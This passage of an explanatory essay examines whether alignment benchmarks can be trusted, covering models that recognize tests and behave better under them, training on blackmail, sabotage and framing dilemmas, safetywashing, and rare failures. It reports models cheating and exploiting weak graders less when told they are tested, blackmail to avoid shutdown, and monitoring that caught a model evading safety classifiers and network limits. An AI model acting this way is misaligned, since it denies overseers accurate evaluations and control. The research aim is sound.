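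| Explaining internal workings (MIB) | experiments on the network | yes | yes | partly, a workshop's organizers | three teams in one round, 2025 |

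## Could any score stand for AI alignment as a whole?

A developer could combine the five measures into one number, much as SPEC combines a computer's speeds on different programs. For that number to stand for alignment, a model with a high score would have to behave well in situations nobody had tested. Speech researchers relied on a weaker version of this assumption, that a recognizer would do about as well on new speech as on the test recordings. It often did worse, but users could see the wrong words on the page. An alignment score can mislead in more ways, including some that users couldn't notice.

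### Models that recognize the test

A speech recognizer processed NIST's recordings as it processed any other sound, but language models can often distinguish tests from real use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i et al., 2026) recounts an early case from 2024, when Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus suggested during a retrieval task that someone might have inserted part of the material "as a joke or to test if I was paying attention".

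Joe Needham and colleagues made the first systematic measurement of how well models recognize tests in 2025. They collected 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources and asked nine leading models which came from tests. They reported the results as AUROC, the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect recognition gives 1. The highest scores were 0.83 overall and 0.95 for transcripts of AI agents at work.

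Li and colleagues repeated the exercise with 12 newer models and 746 transcripts, 333 of them from real use. After reading a transcript, a model answered up to five questions, such as whether a subtly wrong answer would have harmed anyone. The transcript's score was the share of answers that pointed to a test. AUROC ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than that company's older models.

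These figures measure what models can do when asked, not whether they do it unprompted. They also depend on which model wrote the transcripts. Every model rated conversations written by Claude models as more like real use than those written by other companies' models. Among real conversations, the model that wrote them accounted for 11% of the variation in scores, although it should have made no difference.

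The system cards that developers publish with new models give some idea of whether models recognize tests unprompted. Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned being tested significantly more often than earlier models. It also found that Claude Mythos 5 did not always mention it when it recognized a test, so counting such remarks misses some cases. For Mythos 5.2, the company therefore looked for signs of recognition in the model's internal activity. A judge decided whether the model had treated the situation as a test and let this shape a substantive choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) quotes a rate of 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 36%, 35% and 32% for three earlier models. It criticizes the system card for giving little or no indication of how, or how much, the choices changed. Without that information, a reader cannot tell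 how far to discount the audit's scores.

One small experiment suggests that the effect can be large. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task that tempted it to cheat, and it cheated in 34% of attempts. The rate fell to 7% when peralice added a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The same line made little difference for the previous version, Fable 5.1 (57% and 53%). On a larger set of such traps, Fable 5.2 cheated about a third as often as Claude Opus 5.5, but peralice's impression was that it lied and exploited weak grading programs about as much. A ranking based on the traps would have made Fable 5.2 look much more honest than Opus 5.5. The work took only a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative.

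Other research is mixed. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites one experiment in which adding or removing thoughts about being tested changed how often a model acted covertly, and another in which doing so had at most a small effect on the answers of openly available models. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) found that models very rarely mentioned being tested in its own tasks, but warns that they probably sometimes noticed without mentioning it. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), an outside evaluator declined to give an alignment assessment because the model appeared to recognize the evaluation.

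Researchers have tried to suppress models' recognition that they are being tested. Hua and colleagues trained a model to behave differently when it recognized a test, then adjusted its internal activity until it behaved during the test as it did with real users. They could tell that the adjustment had worked because they had trained the difference into the model, but nobody knows how an ordinary model would have behaved outside the test. The method also requires access to the model's internal activity, which developers of the leading closed models do not normally give outsiders.

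Another approach is to make tests from real conversations. OpenAI researchers proposed removing the last reply from a conversation and having the model under test write a new one. Li and colleagues found that even after they replaced the last nine messages in a conversation, the original model's style still affected how much the conversation looked like a test.

A tester could also measure the difference directly by running every test with and without a line like peralice's. A large gap between the two scores would be a clear warning, but a small gap is harder to interpret because a model that recognizes the test without being told will behave equally well both times.

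### Training on the tested case

Developers can also spoil a test by training on cases like it, even if the model never notices it is being tested. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) studied this at Anthropic with three fictional dilemmas. In one, a model learns that an engineer is about to shut it down and is having an affair, which gives it an opportunity for blackmail. The others tempt it to sabotage research or to frame someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of trials on average.

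The researchers first generated thousands of similar dilemmas and trained the model on transcripts in which an AI resisted the temptation. They then tried transcripts in which the AI also reasoned about its ethics. Finally, they tried conversations in which the user, rather than the AI, faced the dilemma and the AI gave advice. The sizes below are in tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

| Training data | Size | Misbehaviour in the three dilemmas |
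|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| An AI resists similar temptations | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| An AI resists them and reasons about its values | about 30 million | about 3% |
| The same, with more examples | about 85 million | about 1% |
| An AI advises a user who faces a dilemma | 3 million | about 1% |

The last two methods did equally well on the dilemmas. But training on dilemmas like those in the test did not reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits, where the model trained to give advice did best. Kutasov and colleagues consider training on such dilemmas risky because it removes the behaviour that would have alerted them to a problem while leaving most of the problem in place. They had seen this in a released product, Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained on such dilemmas. It almost never resorted to blackmail in the test, but it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more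 often than the later Opus 4.5.

The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. Claude drafted each answer and then rewrote it to fit Anthropic's constitution, the company's statement of how Claude should behave and why. Without the rewriting, the rate of misbehaviour rose to 19%. Training on documents about the constitution, together with stories about AIs that behave well, also improved behaviour in the dilemmas and cut the blackmail rate in one experiment from 65% to 19%.

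These results partly answer the doubt, because they show that some training carries over and that a separate test can detect when it doesn't. DARPA's speech contractors also did better on the tests than on their sponsors' real tasks, and they still made progress. But Kutasov and colleagues worked mostly with Anthropic's smaller models, cannot fully explain why the better methods worked, and acknowledge that their audits cover a limited set of failures. A developer who started training on the audits would also need new ones for testing.

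Other work at Anthropic suggests that good generalization is hard to achieve reliably. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) gave two models identical alignment training, but the models ended up with different values because they had earlier been trained on different documents about how they should behave. A test that covered only the situations in the shared training might not have detected the difference. Kutasov and colleagues found that models trained on the constitution gave different answers when asked what they thought than when asked what Claude thought. The gap persisted even in Claude Opus 4.5, and the researchers took it as a sign that the model had not fully adopted the character they were trying to teach.

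### Safety scores that follow ability

A score can also rise for reasons unrelated to alignment research. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) examined whether common safety benchmarks measured anything beyond a model's general ability.

They took 26 chat models and 12 tests of knowledge and reasoning, and put all the test scores on a common scale. They then calculated the weighted total on which the models differed most from one another:

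ability of a model = sum over the tests of (weight of the test × the model's score on it)

This single number captured 71% of the variation in the models' scores. The researchers then ranked the models by ability and by each safety benchmark, and compared the rankings with Spearman's correlation. If d is the difference between a model's two ranks and n is the number of models, then without ties

correlation = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n × (n² − 1))

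Suppose there are five models and the two rankings are identical except that the top two models change places. The sum of d² is 2, and the correlation is 1 − 12/120, or 90%. Identical rankings give 100%, and opposite ones give −100%. The tests of ability had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another, so a safety benchmark with a figure that high is no more distinct from ability than they are from each other. These are some of the results:

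| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with ability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | understanding long passages, used in research on supervising stronger models | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | recognizing everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | giving answers that people prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | treating groups equally in decisions | 33.2% |
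| MACHIAVELLI | avoiding harm and power-seeking in text games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | not simply repeating the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |

A company could train a larger model, get a higher score on the first four and present this as progress on safety, which the researchers call safetywashing. More capable models tended to do worse on the last two. The researchers found it hard to guess in advance which benchmarks would correlate with ability, and recommended that every new safety benchmark report that correlation.

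The choice of formula could matter as much as the subject being measured. A model is well calibrated if it is right 70% of the time when it claims to be 70% sure. One standard measure of calibration error had a correlation of only 20.1% with accuracy on a general knowledge test. Another measure, the Brier score, also rewards a model for being right, and had a correlation of 95.5%.

A benchmark that correlates highly with general capability can still be useful, because users benefit if more capable models repeat fewer misconceptions. But a sponsor can't tell from the score whether alignment research contributed anything. DARPA didn't have this problem with speech, because the ability to transcribe was exactly what it was paying for.

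The correlations also describe one set of models at one time. Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 was markedly less sycophantic than its predecessor, so sycophancy need not get worse as models improve. The problem of confusing safety with ability largely disappears when researchers compare methods on one fixed model, as in the experiments on weak supervision and on the ten known failures. Ren and colleagues grant that even the Brier score may isolate calibration in that case. The confusion is most likely in a public ranking of different companies' models. MASK was an attempt to avoid it by taking its answer key from each model itself.

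Some critics doubt that progress in alignment can be separated from progress in capabilities. The forum essay *What just happened?* argues that alignment researchers played a major role in advancing AI's capabilities over the past decade, and that the distinction between alignment and capabilities research lost most of its meaning as a result. If that is right, research that improves scores on an alignment benchmark could also advance capabilities, even if the scores themselves are independent of ability.

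### Work that nobody can mark

Any careful listener could supply the right answer for a speech test. For work beyond human skill, such as a plan for supervising AI systems more capable than their designers, nobody can simply look up or write down the right answer. Experts can offer opinions, but these are uncertain even for ordinary alignment research.

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) measured how uncertain researchers' judgments of proposed safety experiments are. Baig and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 write 135 proposals and recruited ten researchers with between six months and four years of experience in the field. Four of the researchers scored each proposal from 1 to 5, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues checked a researcher's preference between two proposals against the preferences of the two researchers in the other pair.

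The researchers agreed 53% of the time before the discussions, hardly better than chance, and 49% of the time afterward. Agreement rose to 68% only for the revised judgments in which a researcher reported strong confidence. For the final benchmark, Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs of proposals in which one researcher was strongly confident about both and had scored them at least two points apart. They estimate that other experts would agree with 77% of these choices. The benchmark therefore leaves out most of the close decisions a research manager has to make.

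The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched the experts' choices 60% of the time. A model that guessed would score between about 40% and 60% in 19 out of 20 tests of this size, so Fable 5's score was at the edge of what luck could produce, and luck could explain the results of all the other models. Fable 5 was also the only model that consistently did better when it reasoned for longer, rising from 48% at low effort to 60% at the maximum. General ability has not raised this score much, which at least makes TASTE hard to use for safetywashing.

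The experts may have disagreed as often as they did because the task was too rushed. A reader who commented on the *TASTE* announcement calculated that they had spent about ten minutes on each proposal, and thought this too little for a considered opinion. The reader made the same complaint about the models, which used few tokens and apparently could not search the web. With more time the experts might have agreed more often, but they might have agreed on the wrong answer, since people who trained in the same programmes can make the same mistakes.

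Researchers could instead judge papers by what happens after publication. *TastyBench*, a related project, ranks papers by how quickly they collect citations. This method needs no expert panel, but it rewards whatever the field already finds interesting, so it couldn't reveal that the whole field was pursuing the wrong ideas.

In some kinds of work, people can often check a result they could not have produced, for example by running a program that verifies each step of a mathematical proof. Baig and colleagues note that most efforts to automate research have concentrated on fields such as mathematics and software, where results are easy to score. *Benchmark Design and Evaluation*, a research agenda from the British government's AI Security Institute, asks for tests of how well AI systems perform where a lack of expertise, money or time limits human evaluation. The weak-supervision experiments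 are tests of this kind, but they don't show whether the same methods work on tasks people can't do.

### Failures too rare to average

An average error rate describes a dictation system fairly, since a system that gets one word in a hundred wrong is still a good product. But an AI agent can have an excellent average and still cause a disaster in one case out of a million.

Suppose a model fails with probability p each time, independently of the other times. The probability that it gets through n trials without failing is (1 − p)^n. To conclude with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below p, a tester needs enough clean trials to bring this probability down to 5%:

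n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p), which is about 3/p when p is small

To support a claim that a model fails no more than once in a million trials, a tester needs about three million trials without a failure. If one failure occurs, the tester needs about 4.7 million trials in all. A model that told no lies on MASK's 500 private examples could still lie about 0.6% of the time. Even a failure rate of one in a million may be too high, because a model that handles a billion requests at that rate would fail 1,000 times.

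Anthropic's own reports show how audits can miss rare behaviour. Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 5 had the best scores of any Claude model to that date on its automated audit. Yet the company's internal monitoring caught the model trying to get around safety classifiers or network restrictions and, more rarely, trying to gain illegitimate access to a service. These incidents made up fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. A benchmark of 3,000 examples, about the size Hendrycks and Woodside recommend, would have at least a 74% chance of including no behaviour that rare.

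Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 also shows that a developer may give more weight to a few incidents than to an average. On the automated audit, Mythos 5.1 did slightly worse than Opus 5 but better than Mythos 5. Anthropic still raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, from "very low" to "low", citing uncertainty after recent disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity evaluations.

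Testers can reduce the number of trials by concentrating on dangerous situations, where failures should be more common. Monitoring real use supplies far more cases than any benchmark, but it finds a failure only after it has happened. Testers could also divide the problem by adding a separate monitor that stops bad actions before they take effect. If the model misbehaves less than once in 10,000 times and the monitor misses fewer than one bad action in 100, a bad action takes effect less than once in a million times. Checking the first figure takes about 30,000 trials without misbehavior, and checking the second takes about 300 bad actions, all of them caught.

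The multiplication is valid only if the monitor is as likely to catch the model's real misbehaviour as the bad actions in the test. A model that misbehaved mainly when it expected to escape notice would break that assumption. The simpler calculation assumes that the trials resemble real use. If a model behaves well because it recognizes a test, three million clean trials are little evidence of how it will behave elsewhere. Ordinary trials also cannot cover a situation that has not arisen yet, such as a model's first real opportunity to disable its supervision permanently.

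### Looking where the light is

Some critics think measurement has already led alignment research astray. In *The Field of AI Alignment*, Wentworth (2024) accuses most of the field of "streetlighting". The term comes from the story, which Prange also told, of a man who searches under a street lamp because the light is better there.

Wentworth explains the pattern by selection. In his example, Alice, a new researcher, works on getting an AI system to reveal what it knows even when someone has tampered with the sensors people rely on. She finds the problem very hard, correctly sees that she is getting nowhere, and leaves for another subject. Bob works on having AI systems debate each other. He produces small, tangible results, feels that he is making progress, and keeps his funding. Nobody can easily measure whether his work will help humanity survive, but his results are easy to see. Over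 time the field fills with people like Bob. Wentworth would recruit people with about the technical skill of a physics postdoc, who he thinks can find a way into the hard problems, and keep them mostly separate from the present field.

Wentworth does not try to prove that the field is working on the wrong problems, and refers readers to other essays for that. He concedes that the selection he describes would happen even if the easy problems were the right ones. One later reviewer on the same forum objected that much of what Wentworth calls streetlighting is a sensible preference for problems researchers can solve. Another found the description insightful, but thought researchers could also do great work by following their curiosity, without aiming directly at the final problem.

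The history of speech recognition offers a stronger reply. In 1969 Pierce also accused a field of producing impressive results without addressing the real difficulty, and he thought a general recognizer would need something like a native speaker's intelligence. The IBM group then made steady progress by counting three-word sequences. Its members were a lot like Bob, in that they kept a language model they considered crude because it lowered the error rate. In the forum post *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment*, Leopold Aschenbrenner makes a similar case from more recent experience. He points out that nearly all progress in deep learning has come from experiments, "often via dumb hacks and intuitions", and expects progress in alignment to come the same way.

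The parallel is a reason to distrust confident pessimism. Pierce was an outstanding engineer who knew the field's weaknesses, but he still misjudged how far simple methods could go once researchers could measure each improvement. Wentworth has no proof that work on today's measurable problems won't advance alignment, just as Pierce had no proof that work on speech recognizers would fail.

But IBM's engineers could see every mistake their recognizer made, because they had the correct transcript, and they could try again the next day. In Wentworth's example of the tampered sensors, engineers can't correct mistakes this way because the evidence of failure is missing. The success of the statistical method is therefore weak evidence about such problems. The speech tasks also formed a series, in which methods that worked on questions about ships later worked, after much improvement, on newspapers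 and telephone calls. Nobody knows whether reducing sycophancy in today's models is an early step in a similar series that ends with systems more capable than their supervisors.

Pierce was also partly right. He wanted researchers to understand speech, and recognizers improved for decades without giving them much of that understanding. People who wanted dictation didn't need it, since they could read the output and correct it. Someone deciding whether to trust an AI system in a situation that nobody can test in advance has a greater need to understand why it behaves as it does.
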